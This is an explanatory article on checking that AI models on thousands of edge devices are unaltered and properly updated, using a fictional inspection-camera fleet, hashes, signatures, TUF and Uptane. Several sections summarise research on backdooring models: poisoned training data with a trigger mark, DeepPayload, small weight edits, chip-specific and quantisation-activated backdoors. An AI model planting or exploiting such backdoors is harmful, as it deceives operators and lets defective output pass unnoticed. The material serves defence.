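# Verifying that AI models on many edge devices are the same, unaltered and properly updated

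## Edge fleets, the models they run, and how those models can be altered

Edge AI means running a machine-learning model on or near the device where the data is produced, instead of in a central data centre. The model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a program uses to turn an input, such as a photograph of a machine part, into an output, such as a judgement on whether the part is cracked. A computer that does this locally is an edge device. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's July 2026 guidance on edge AI lists as examples smartphones with built-in assistants, industrial controllers, autonomous vehicles, drones, smart sensors and medical diagnostic devices.

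Organisations run models on edge devices because answers come back faster, less data crosses the network, and the device keeps working when the connection drops. They usually train the model centrally and send out copies, so one trained model can run on thousands of machines. A fleet is all the devices that one operator expects to run approved versions of a model. Months after sending out the copies, the operator needs to know which version each device runs and whether anyone has changed it.

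A fictional but fairly typical company operates 10,000 inspection cameras in its own and its customers' factories. Each camera photographs parts on a production line and rejects the defective ones. The company bought the cameras over several years, so they contain three types of chip. It is now moving the fleet from version 7 of its defect-detection model to version 8. Some cameras go weeks without a network connection. Some have permission to adjust their copy of the model to the lighting and products of their own line.

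### Why the operator cannot simply look

A firm that runs a model on its own server can lock the room, log in and read the model file. A camera on a factory floor hangs in a building that the operator may not own, where technicians, cleaners and anyone else on the floor can reach it. Logging in remotely gives limited assurance, because the response comes from software on the device being checked. Someone who has replaced the model may also have replaced the program that reports on it with one that sends the operator a copy of the original model.

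The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security points out that offline operation delays both patching and oversight. *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Computing on Distributed Intelligence and Model Optimization* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes limited processing power and battery life as basic constraints on edge AI, and any checking has to share both with the camera's actual work. Mixed hardware also makes models harder to compare, because three chip types usually need three different model files, and the same model can give slightly different numbers on different chips even when nobody has altered it.

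Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, a security article of September 2026, says that edge AI shifts who has to decide what to trust. With cloud AI, separate companies own the hardware, the platform and the weights, and vouch for them. With edge AI, the customer operates more of the stack and has to establish that trust for itself. Both parties face risk, because the provider's model sits on a machine the provider does not control, and the customer's data, credentials and physical equipment share that machine with the model. Microsoft wants the runtime (the platform and software that will execute the model) and the components (the weights and other files that go into it) checked separately before anyone releases weights, keys or data to a device. Both checks are needed because a sound platform can load a poisoned model, and a sound model can run on a compromised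 platform.

Some of the detailed advice fits the cameras badly. Microsoft treats approval as a renewable lease, which expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. A camera that has been offline for three weeks cannot send fresh evidence to head office or receive a revocation from it, so either the check has to run on the camera or the camera has to stop inspecting until it reconnects. The article also recommends that on-site changes show up as departures from the approved measurements, so that they never become the new baseline unnoticed. That works well for a camera whose model should never change, but a camera with permission to adapt would set off the alarm every time it did so. The article presents these as design patterns and gives no measurements of how well they work, and Microsoft sells products in this area.

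### What determines a deployed model's behaviour

The camera's output depends on several things besides the model file, and changing any of them can affect the output.

A model may have an adapter alongside its base weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model to one task or site without changing the base file, so an operator who checks only the base file will miss a change in the adapter.

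Preprocessing code crops the photograph, resizes it and corrects its brightness before the model receives it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of attacks and defences, describes an experiment in which researchers altered this step rather than the models. They succeeded against 81.56% of 320 mobile apps built on ML Kit, Google's toolkit for on-device machine learning, and needed no knowledge of the models.

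The runtime is the software that executes the model, including libraries, drivers and the operating system. Dhekne (2026) observes in *Modelstamp* that the runtime can change while the stored model stays identical to the last byte. She presents a small Python library that records the runtime along with the model file and checks both before loading.

A model's configuration can matter as much as anything it has learned. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of someone changing a safety alarm's trigger from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the models built into Apple's operating systems, describes a subtler case. The US-English filter that sorts text messages has a separate settings file, which sets the threshold for "promotional" at 0.85. Any message that scores lower is classed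 as "transactional", and the analysis found no further rule behind that classification.

Devices that run a language model also have a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user input. If the inspection cameras used such a model to write their shift reports, changing one sentence in the prompt could make the model omit a type of defect from the reports, even though its weights were unchanged.

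The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what a "software bill of materials" for AI, an inventory of a system's components, should contain. The list includes a hash of the model (explained below), the model's lineage, the software it depends on, and how its inputs are preprocessed.

Worse results from the camera are weak evidence of tampering, because the production process may have changed instead. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, warns that such changes can make a model less accurate. If the factory switches to a shinier alloy, a change that appears in no inventory, version 8 may start missing scratches even though every file is exactly as released.

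### Version 8 on its way to the camera

**Training.** The company trains version 8 on labelled photographs of parts. An employee on the training team, or an outsider who can slip photographs into the data, could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker. For example, an attacker who wants to get substandard parts past inspection might use a small ink mark as the trigger. Training is the worst stage for an alteration because every later check will correctly confirm that the cameras run the model the company released.

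**Conversion.** The cameras cannot run the file that comes out of training. Engineers convert it for each of the three chips, usually with quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits smaller hardware. *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility* (Tzoumas, 2026), an interview study hosted by the edge-AI company Latent AI, notes that reviewers inspect the model before conversion, but the devices run the converted file. Outside firms often supply the conversion tools or do the work. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists such third-party services among the places where an attacker might interfere. They appeal to attackers because one compromised converter can affect the models of all its customers.

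**Release.** The company places three approved files on a distribution server. Anyone who controls that server can swap them. *Sentry* (2025) presents a system for authenticating models as they load. The threats it covers include a compromised hub, interception on the way to the user, and tampering in the user's storage.

In a staged rollout, a careful operator sends version 8 to perhaps a hundred cameras, watches them for a few days, then continues in larger batches. During this period, an attacker on the network path could substitute a file. They could also block the update to keep a camera on version 7, which is useful to them if version 7 has a known weakness. A factory manager who postpones the update until the end of a production run also keeps cameras on version 7, but with no ill intent. Since the fleet contains both versions for weeks, it is normal for a camera to differ from its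 neighbours. Real devices can be more complicated. Agyemang and colleagues describe three routes by which models reach an Apple device: inside the operating system, as separately packaged variants for testing, and as downloads on demand.

Physical access and local administrator rights matter most for altering a model stored on the device. The person who has them might be an intruder, or a technician who wants fewer false alarms. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report on DeepPayload, a 2021 attack that inserts a backdoor into models that developers have already compiled and shipped, without needing the training data. It worked on 54 of 116 Android apps.

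On a virtual iPhone with its protections disabled, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in the weights of a model that predicts user interactions. The output flipped on seven of eight test inputs, and the eighth became a tie. Apple's devices check the system volume as a whole when they start up, but the researchers found nothing that checked an individual weight file when a program loaded it. An attacker would need control of the start-up process, which ordinary administrator access on a stock phone does not give. The researchers also loaded the models directly and did not observe a phone feature acting on a wrong answer. Other devices can have the same gap in time between checking a file and using it.

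The running copy of the model sits in the **memory** of the processor or graphics chip. The threat model of *Sentry* covers attacks only up to the moment of loading. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* also covers attackers who modify parameters in memory after the first check has passed. Such a change does not alter the stored file and disappears when the camera restarts.

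Nobody seems to have published a trustworthy figure for how often any of this happens to working fleets. The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues collects percentages, but these are success rates from experiments. For example, researchers tried to compromise 116 apps and succeeded with 54, which doesn't show how many apps criminals have altered. Research on tampering is also rather thin. Of the 17 attack papers the review selected, two concern the integrity of the model or its pipeline, four concern stealing models and six concern misleading inputs. A lack of reported tampering is also weak evidence that none has occurred, because an operator that never checks its cameras won't find any.

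### Hashes, signatures, secret keys and protected hardware

Nearly every defence against these alterations uses the same few tools.

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file and that in practice changes whenever any bit of the file changes. With the common method SHA-256, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Two parties can therefore compare large files by comparing 64 characters. Agyemang and colleagues used hashes to show that all 22 model files of one type on the iPad were identical to their iPhone counterparts. Three other models on Apple TV had the same weight files as the copies elsewhere and differed only in an internal build label. Comparing hashes of the whole package would reveal a mismatch, but not whether the cause was a changed label or a backdoor.

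A hash does not show who made a file, so the company also uses a signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company keeps the secret key at head office and signs the hash of version 8. Each camera carries the public key and rejects any file whose signature does not match. A thief who opens a camera finds only the public key, which cannot be used to sign files. Some simpler schemes, including an option in Dhekne's Modelstamp, use one shared secret for both making and checking the value. If all the cameras held the same secret, a thief could use one stolen camera to forge approvals for the other 9,999. A valid signature shows only that the company signed the file, so a model that picked up a backdoor from its training data before signing would still pass the check.

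A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that is isolated from the main operating system and can protect data and sign evidence about what it runs. If each camera keeps its own secret key inside its TEE, an intruder who takes over the camera's operating system may be able to obtain signatures while he has access, but the isolation is meant to stop him from copying the key and impersonating the camera from elsewhere. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that numerous studies have found ways around such isolation. They also describe many designs that place only a model's most sensitive layers inside the TEE, because protected memory is scarce.

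### Three questions about each camera

With these tools the company can ask whether a camera is running an approved version, whether anyone or anything has altered that version, and whether someone with the right to do so authorised the alteration. The answer to one question does not always determine the answers to the others, as a few cases from the rollout show.

| What happened | Approved version? | Altered? | Authorised? |
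|---|---|---|---|
| The camera installed version 8 last night | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| The camera has been offline for three weeks and still runs version 7 | Only until the company withdraws version 7 | No | Does not arise |
| The camera adjusted its copy of version 8 to new lighting, within its permission | Yes | Yes, in the weights | Yes |
| A technician changed the rejection threshold without permission, to stop false alarms | Yes | Yes, in the configuration | No |
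| An intruder edited the weights of version 8 | Yes | Yes, in the weights | No |

Whether a change is authorised does not determine whether it is harmful. The permitted adjustment to new lighting could make the camera miss hairline cracks, and the technician's forbidden change could be an improvement.

Comparing files cannot distinguish the permitted adjustment from the intruder's edit, because both cameras started from version 8 and both now hold weights that don't match it. Agyemang and colleagues found the same problem on Apple's devices, where three of the models come with hooks for retraining on the phone. They concluded that personalisation, the intended use, is indistinguishable from tampering at the file level. To tell the two cameras apart, the company needs a record of what it permitted and evidence of how each change came about.

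## What it means for two copies to be the same model

Before the company can check whether a camera runs version 8, it has to decide what counts as version 8. The training team produced one file, but the cameras run three files converted from it, and two cameras with the same file can still give different results for the same part. Engineers use "the same model" for at least four relations between copies, and showing that one holds may not show whether the others do.

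### Four relations

Two copies are *identical files* if every bit matches, which operators check in practice by comparing hashes. The check gives a yes-or-no answer. If camera A's file matches B's and B's matches C's, then A's also matches C's, so the company can compare each camera's hash with the expected one instead of comparing cameras with each other.

Two copies share an *approved derivation* if both came from the same source file through conversions that the company approved, each using a particular tool with particular settings. Their hashes will normally differ, and the files may not show their common origin, so the company needs a record of how each copy was made.

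Copies A and B are *equal within a tolerance* ε on a set of inputs X if |f_A(x) − f_B(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X, where f_A(x) is the number that copy A outputs for input x, such as the probability that a part is cracked. Unlike identity, this relation is not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.01, outputs of 0.700 and 0.708 count as equal, and so do 0.708 and 0.716, but 0.700 and 0.716 do not. A company should therefore compare every copy with one fixed reference, because if it compared each new copy with the previous one, the copies could move far from the approved model without ever failing a check.

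The loosest relation allows individual answers to differ. Two copies are *statistically indistinguishable* on a stated set of inputs if a chosen test, with a chosen error rate, finds no more difference between them than among approved copies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which is about checking companies that run language models for others, frames the question as whether a discrepancy is only benign numerical noise or the provider departed from the specification. It measures the benign range on every configuration that the verifier accepts.

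Whether a test finds a difference between two copies depends heavily on the number of inputs. Suppose an altered copy disagrees with the original on one photograph in 10,000. A test with 1,000 random photographs will miss the difference with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. More photographs won't reveal a backdoor that responds to an ink mark if none of them has the mark.

### Why the order of addition matters

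Identical files can produce different outputs because computers round. They usually hold a model's intermediate results as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Imagine a computer that keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

- (1000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding the other 4 again gives 1004, which again rounds to 1000.
- 1000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

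The exact answer is 1008. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example in the programming language Python, where (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

A model computes its output through a great many sums. The order of each sum depends on the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular type of chip. To keep many processing units busy, a kernel may split a long sum into pieces, add up the pieces separately and combine the results. Chips differ in how many units they have and which instructions they support, so the runtime selects different kernels for them. These kernels group the numbers differently, which can change the result slightly. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*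 (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation whose exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 graphics chip gave 0.99999994, and an Nvidia H100 gave 0.99999905. The paper concludes that a trained model is a family of very similar functions that vary with the chip.

An error in the seventh decimal place rarely changes a camera's classification of a part, but it can when two answers are almost tied, such as when the model calculates a 50.00001% chance that the part is cracked.

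Language models are more exposed, because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The software always took the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so the answers should have been identical. Instead, the model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the answers diverged further from there.

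Thinking Machines Lab attributes variation in a language model's answers to batching. A server processes several requests together to save time, and the size of the batch can change how the kernels split their sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can change with the number of other people using the service. The lab rejects the popular explanation that the variation arises because a chip's processing units finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives the same bits every time.

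The lab then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, they increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on the same kernels and reports a slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for the lab's version.

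Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of batch size but not of a different chip or software version. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat exact comparison as possible when the model, software and device are all fixed, and expect to need statistical tests otherwise. The inspection cameras gain little from batch-invariant kernels because each camera examines one photograph at a time, so its batch size is already constant. The company's difficulty is that its cameras use three types of chip. A factory gateway that runs one model for twenty cameras would gain more from these kernels.

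### What measurements across devices found

An early study of the problem, *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020), tested one image classifier, MobileNetV2, with the same weights on photographs from five phones. The phones were fixed in front of a computer screen in a closed room with light-blocking curtains. They took 68,125 photographs, from five angles, of pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks on the screen. Accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the images, the model labelled one phone's photograph correctly and another's incorrectly. This count leaves out images that the model mislabelled in different ways for different phones, so it may understate the disagreement.

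The model had not changed, but its input differed because each phone has its own lens, sensor, image processing and compression. After processing raw photographs with two different programs, the model labeled 14.11% of the images correctly in one version and incorrectly in the other. With images saved in four different file formats, the figure was 9.66%.

In a separate test that took the cameras out of the comparison, Cidon and colleagues sent the same image files to five other phones and ran the model on each. Only 0.64% of the images produced the same kind of disagreement. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones agreed exactly with each other, and so did the Samsung, Google and Sony phones. The researchers hashed the images after each phone had opened them and found that the two groups decoded JPEG files into slightly different pixels. When they repeated the test with PNG files, which preserve pixel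 values exactly, the disagreement vanished. They concluded that processors and operating systems were not a major source of disagreement in their set-up.

Newer work supports that conclusion only for devices whose runtimes use equivalent kernels. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026), a preprint from the company Capicú Technologies, describes a test of a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards with three designs of ARM processor. With the runtime's default kernels, the full-precision outputs for 1,000 images matched to the last bit on all four boards. Switching one board to another set of kernels changed all 1,000 outputs but none of the predicted labels.

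The 8-bit version of the classifier gave byte-identical outputs in every condition. Two larger image models, also quantised to 8 bits, gave bit-identical outputs on two of the boards for 500 images each. Integer addition involves no rounding, so the order of the additions does not affect the result. However, some instructions on Intel-type chips cap an intermediate sum at 32,767, and the order matters again when a sum exceeds that cap, as 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900 does. The 8-bit versions of the larger models also disagreed with their full-precision originals on 8.0% and 6.8% of the labels, on the same images on both boards. A fleet of 8-bit cameras may therefore all agree with one another and still differ from the model that the training team tested.

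Language models on a small board show larger differences. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) ran the same model files on a Mac and a Qualcomm development board, testing them with multiple-choice questions about drone missions. One model scored 69.30% on the Mac and 68.30% on the board, a difference small enough to be chance. But it gave different answers to 224 of 1,999 questions, about one in nine. A smaller model gave different answers to 56 questions, though its total score differed by only one question. The researchers reran 20 of the changed questions for each model, three times on each machine, and every disagreement recurred. Because each machine repeated its own answers, retesting on one device would not have revealed the difference. The two machines also used different runtimes, so the experiment doesn't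 show how much the chip contributed.

Differences also arise between chips from different makers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares 87,840 models that ran successfully on every platform in its study, and finds departures from the baseline in 0.2% of them on AMD hardware and 0.4% on Intel hardware. It attributes these to flawed implementations of some operations, as well as to scheduling and the treatment of exceptional values. Some differences between chips are therefore bugs, and an operator should not assume that they are all harmless rounding.

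The phone study's distinction between a changed picture and a changed calculation is useful for diagnosis. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) reports tests on 180 trained text classifiers in which only the running conditions varied. Changes to the calculation alone flipped labels only where the two leading answers were nearly tied. Changes to the input, caused by filler that shifted the position of each word, flipped labels even when the model had been confident. If images behave the same way, a camera that changes its label for an obviously cracked part has probably received different pixels or a different model, whereas a changed label for a borderline part may be due to rounding. With 16-bit numbers, changing only the shape of the batch shifted as much as 56.7 percentage points of probability. A company that monitors only the labels would miss shifts that don't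 cross a threshold.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the four relations to cases the inspection company could encounter. "Measure" means the answer depends on the model and the chosen tolerance or test.

| Case | Identical files? | Approved derivation? | Equal within a tolerance? | Statistically indistinguishable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model file, two image decoders | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not for every photograph | Often, if few photographs change |
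| One source compiled for three chips | No | Yes | Measure on each chip | Measure on each chip |
| A quantised copy | No | Yes, if the company approved the conversion | Rarely, if the tolerance is tight | Measure |
| A single altered weight | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Same weights, different system prompt | Yes, for the weights | Yes, for the weights | Depends on whether the prompt counts as input | Depends on whether the prompt counts as input |

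A hash will expose a single altered weight, but a behavioural comparison may not. Some small edits change a model's behaviour drastically, as Agyemang and colleagues' 16-byte change did on the virtual iPhone. Others can be mistaken for the benign differences between chips. Möller and colleagues altered image models so that a chosen picture got the correct label on one chip and a wrong label on another. They succeeded in more than 90% of attempts for almost every pairing of chips, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. An engineer who tested the picture only on the chip that labels it correctly would see nothing wrong. The experiments used Nvidia graphics processors, mostly of the kind found in data centres, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on the processor in a camera. The attack is still a good reason to test version 8 on all three of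 the chips that will run it, and not to dismiss every discrepancy between them as noise.

The system prompt can be treated as part of the model or as part of its input. Karvonen and colleagues use a specification that fixes the model, its numerical precision, its sampling settings and its random seed, but treats the text of the prompt as input. If the language model that writes the shift reports were checked this way, a verifier who replayed a camera's logged input, including an altered system prompt, would reproduce the camera's output and not detect the alteration. The company would do better to treat the approved prompt and the image decoder as part of the release and hash them along with the weights.

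### One approved source, many approved files

Since the three chips need three different files, the company cannot approve version 8 by publishing one hash. It needs a table that maps the source file to each converted file, and each converted file to the hardware that may run it. Version 7 is still permitted during the rollout, so there are six approved hashes. The company must check whether each camera's file matches a hash approved for that camera's chip.

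Real tables are longer, because an old camera may be limited to an old driver that needs its own converted file. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which embedded hardware stays in service for more than five years, and describes deployment as a sequence of steps that includes optimisation and conversion. Each row therefore has to record the source hash, the conversion tool and its version, the settings, and the runtime on which the company tested the result.

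Small omissions from that record can matter. Michelson and colleagues converted one model, Gemma, to 4 bits twice, starting from weights in two different 16-bit formats. The version made from one format produced invalid numbers on all six requests they sampled, while the other worked and scored 70.20%. The record of the runtime can also be wrong. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra asked their software to use a particular set of kernels, and it ran the default ones without reporting an error.

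*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record for each quantised file. The record contains hashes of the source, the result and the conversion tool, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and this version expired on 2 October 2026. Signed manifests, covered later, can hold the same information.

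A signature on such a record shows only who claims that the file came from version 8, and the claimant may be a compromised conversion firm. The company can check the claim if the conversion is reproducible, meaning that anyone with the same source, tool and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical file. It can ask a second team to repeat the conversion on a separate machine and compare the hashes. An attacker would then have to compromise both machines in the same way to get an altered file past the check.

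Making conversion reproducible often takes some effort. A tool may write the date into the file, or a build label like those on the Apple TV models. Michelson and colleagues had to delete one incorrect declaration from a model file before their board would load it, and they confirmed that every byte of the weights was unchanged. Hashing each layer separately, as Sharif's draft does, makes that kind of comparison easier. Quantisation tools may also use sample inputs to choose how to round (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra used 200 images for their larger models), so the second team needs the same samples. Some devices do the last step of conversion themselves. In one of the routes that Michelson and colleagues tried on the Qualcomm board, the board's own runtime compiles the model into a form that its graphics chip can execute. The company can check the file that it sends to such a device,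 but the device produces the version that finally runs.

Where the bytes cannot match, the company has to use judgement to choose a tolerance. Michelson and colleagues decided in advance to reject any conversion that moved a probability by more than 0.001. One model gave the same answers as its original on all ten trial questions, but on two of them the shift exceeded that limit, reaching 0.00207, and the researchers refused to put the model on the board. Another model passed its publisher's check, which permits differences of 0.05. On a panel of 100 questions, the Mac and the board agreed on 97 answers, but one probability differed by 0.1718. A shift of that size would move many parts across a camera's rejection threshold.

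### Approving the source does not approve the quantised copy

Even if the company has tested version 8 thoroughly at full precision, and two teams have converted it and obtained the same hashes, the converted files could still misbehave, and not only through accidental loss of accuracy. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that passes checks at full precision but behaves maliciously after ordinary quantisation. Sharif's draft reports a success rate of 88.7% for such an attack in 2025 research, but it does not identify the study, and a single experimental result is weak evidence about other models or quantisation methods.

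The attack is possible because quantisation discards information. If a tool rounds weights to one decimal place, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full-precision models turn into the same quantised model. Some of them may behave well at full precision even though the quantised model does not.

Reproducible conversion does not protect against this, because an untampered tool produces the harmful file every time. Sharif's draft recommends rejecting files with unusually large rounding errors, which could catch edits made to the weights during conversion. It would probably not catch a source prepared in advance, since conversion changes each weight only by ordinary rounding. The company has to test the three converted files themselves on the chips that will run them, and approve each one separately.

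## Signed releases and shared records of approved versions

The company now has three tested files of version 8, one for each type of chip, and has to deliver them to 10,000 cameras over networks it does not control. Before installing a file, a camera should check that its bits are exactly those the company released (integrity), that it comes from the company and not an impostor (authenticity), and that it belongs to the current release (freshness). Comparing hashes can establish integrity, and a signature adds authenticity. Neither establishes freshness, because the company's signature on version 7 remains mathematically valid after version 8 comes out.

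### Signing a whole model

A release is usually a folder, which for the cameras would hold the weights, the rejection threshold, the names of the defect types and the preprocessing code. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that signing each file separately is risky because people can mix signed files from different releases. A camera could receive version 8's weights with version 7's threshold, and every signature would pass. Signing the folder as a single block prevents this, but then the company has to sign and send out everything again when one small settings file changes.

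OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) signs a list of the files instead. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of open-source software, published the format in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its parts. The procedure is short:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the folder.
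2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path beside its hash.
3. It signs the manifest and saves manifest and signature together in a small separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. The recipient's software checks the signature, hashes the files that arrived and compares the results with the manifest.

Red Hat demonstrated the check on a signed copy of Granite, an IBM language model. When it deleted the configuration file, the check failed even though the weights were untouched.

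The recipient must also specify whose signature it will accept, since an impostor can produce a valid signature too. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions tell the user to enter the address IBM uses to sign Granite. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, gives an example of this risk in the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). Several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offer Meta's Llama models. One is Meta's, and others belong to security researchers who want to show that users can't rely on a familiar name.

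A publisher can sign with an ordinary secret key, which it then has to guard for years. OMS also supports Sigstore, a set of signing tools and services that removes the need for a long-lived key. The signer, a person or program, logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. An attacker has no long-lived key to steal but can still sign by taking over the account.

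By 2026, several large publishers had adopted OMS. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in its NGC Catalog, and IBM signs its Granite models with the same tools. In mid-2025, OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) described a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. A year later, Maruseac said that Kaggle's upload software generates the signature and its servers verify it. He hopes that PyTorch and JAX, two common frameworks for running models, will eventually check signatures before loading a model, which they do not yet do.

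These adopters publish or host models and do not check them after download, so the inspection company would have to build that check into the software that loads models on its cameras. The tools are also new. Google called version 1.0 of the signing library its first stable release, yet the package page of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labels the software "alpha".

The next major version would help with the company's three converted files by letting a publisher attach a signed claim that model B is a quantised copy of model A, along with claims about test results. OMS files currently hold one claim each, and Maruseac says that a model with a long history could need tens of them. The developers had not settled on a replacement format by July 2026. Their initial proposal put each claim on its own line of a single file, which would let someone delete an inconvenient line.

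### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose version 7 wrongly passes any part with a strip of reflective tape on it. An attacker who recorded the version 7 release on a factory's network last year now sends it to a camera that runs version 8. The hashes match the manifest and the company's signature is genuine, so a camera that checks nothing else will install the old model. This is called a rollback attack, and OMS was not designed to prevent it. Maruseac and colleagues list the model's version among the details they hoped to add to the format later. Sigstore's signatures remain verifiable after the short-lived certificate expires, which suits a camera with no connection but also lets an old release pass the signature check indefinitely.

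An attacker who steals the company's signing key can approve any model. The company cannot simply announce a new key, because every camera still trusts the old one, and the attacker can use it to sign announcements too.

A signature also does not show whether every device received the same release. A dishonest employee with access to the key could sign a special model and send it only to the cameras in one factory. Those cameras would accept it, and the others would keep running the ordinary version 8.

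### Separate keys, expiry dates and counters

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, assume that attackers will sooner or later obtain a key, and try to limit what they can do with it. Their design, The Update Framework (TUF), divides the signing among four roles. The inspection company might set them up like this:

| Role | What it signs | Keys required | Valid for | What a thief with enough of the role's keys could do |
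|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that cameras should trust for each role | 3 of 5, in separate safes | 1 year | Replace all the other keys and take over the system |
| Targets | The approved files, with their hashes and sizes | 2 of 3, kept offline | 3 months | Install a malicious model, but only with both server keys as well |
| Snapshot | The number of the current targets list | 1, on a server | 1 week | Hide a new release for up to 3 months, but only with the timestamp key as well |
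| Timestamp | The number of the current snapshot | 1, on a server | 2 days | Hide a new release for up to a week |

The two server keys are the easiest to steal, because a computer has to use them automatically every day. A thief who steals both can delay updates but cannot make a camera accept a model the thief supplies.

Requiring two of three keys makes theft less likely to succeed. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The thefts may not be independent, though, since a burglar could take two keys kept in the same office.

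Every list has a version number and an expiry date. A camera stores the highest number it has accepted for each list and rejects anything lower, which prevents the rollback to version 7. The expiry date limits how long an attacker can hide a newer list by resending the last one the camera saw.

The counter applies to the targets list, not the model, so if version 8 turns out badly, the company can issue a new list with a higher number that again approves version 7.

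TUF alone does not determine which approved file each device should install, which matters in a fleet with three types of chip and a staged rollout. Cars have the same problem on a smaller scale, since one vehicle can contain dozens of computers from different suppliers. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) adapts TUF to cars by using two repositories. The image repository lists every approved file and uses offline keys. The director repository uses an online key and assigns files to individual vehicles. A car's main computer installs a file only if both repositories list it with the same hash.

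With this arrangement, the inspection company could give version 8 to a hundred cameras first and send each camera the right file for its chip. Someone who stole the director's key could assign a camera the wrong approved file but could not add a file to the approved set. Uptane allows a vehicle's weaker computers to check only the director's list, which saves processing but leaves them open to an attacker who controls both the director and the car's main computer.

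The director also needs a record of what each vehicle has installed, so Uptane has every computer in the vehicle sign a report of its current software. A compromised computer can sign a false report, so the company also needs evidence of what a device has actually loaded, which the next section covers.

SUIT, a group within the Internet Engineering Task Force, works on updates for devices with very little memory. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022) sets out what a SUIT manifest should contain. The manifest includes the file's hash and size and a sequence number that must increase with each release. It also identifies the manufacturer and the class of device, so an attacker cannot break a camera by sending it a genuine file meant for another chip. It can also include installation instructions and an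 expiry date.

A SUIT manifest can also require the device to hold a particular earlier file. This is useful when the company sends only the differences between two versions, which takes much less data than sending a whole model. But such an update would fail on a camera that had adjusted its own copy of version 7, even if it was allowed to, because its weights would no longer match the required file.

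### A camera comes back after a month

Suppose a camera at a remote plant loses its connection on 3 March. It runs version 7 and has stored timestamp number 212 and targets list 14. On 10 March, the company publishes list 15, which approves version 8. Two weeks later, it discovers that version 8 misses one type of crack, and it publishes list 16, which approves only version 8.1. The company also replaces one of the five root keys because the person who held it has left. The camera reconnects on 4 April through a factory network where an attacker has recorded all of these messages.

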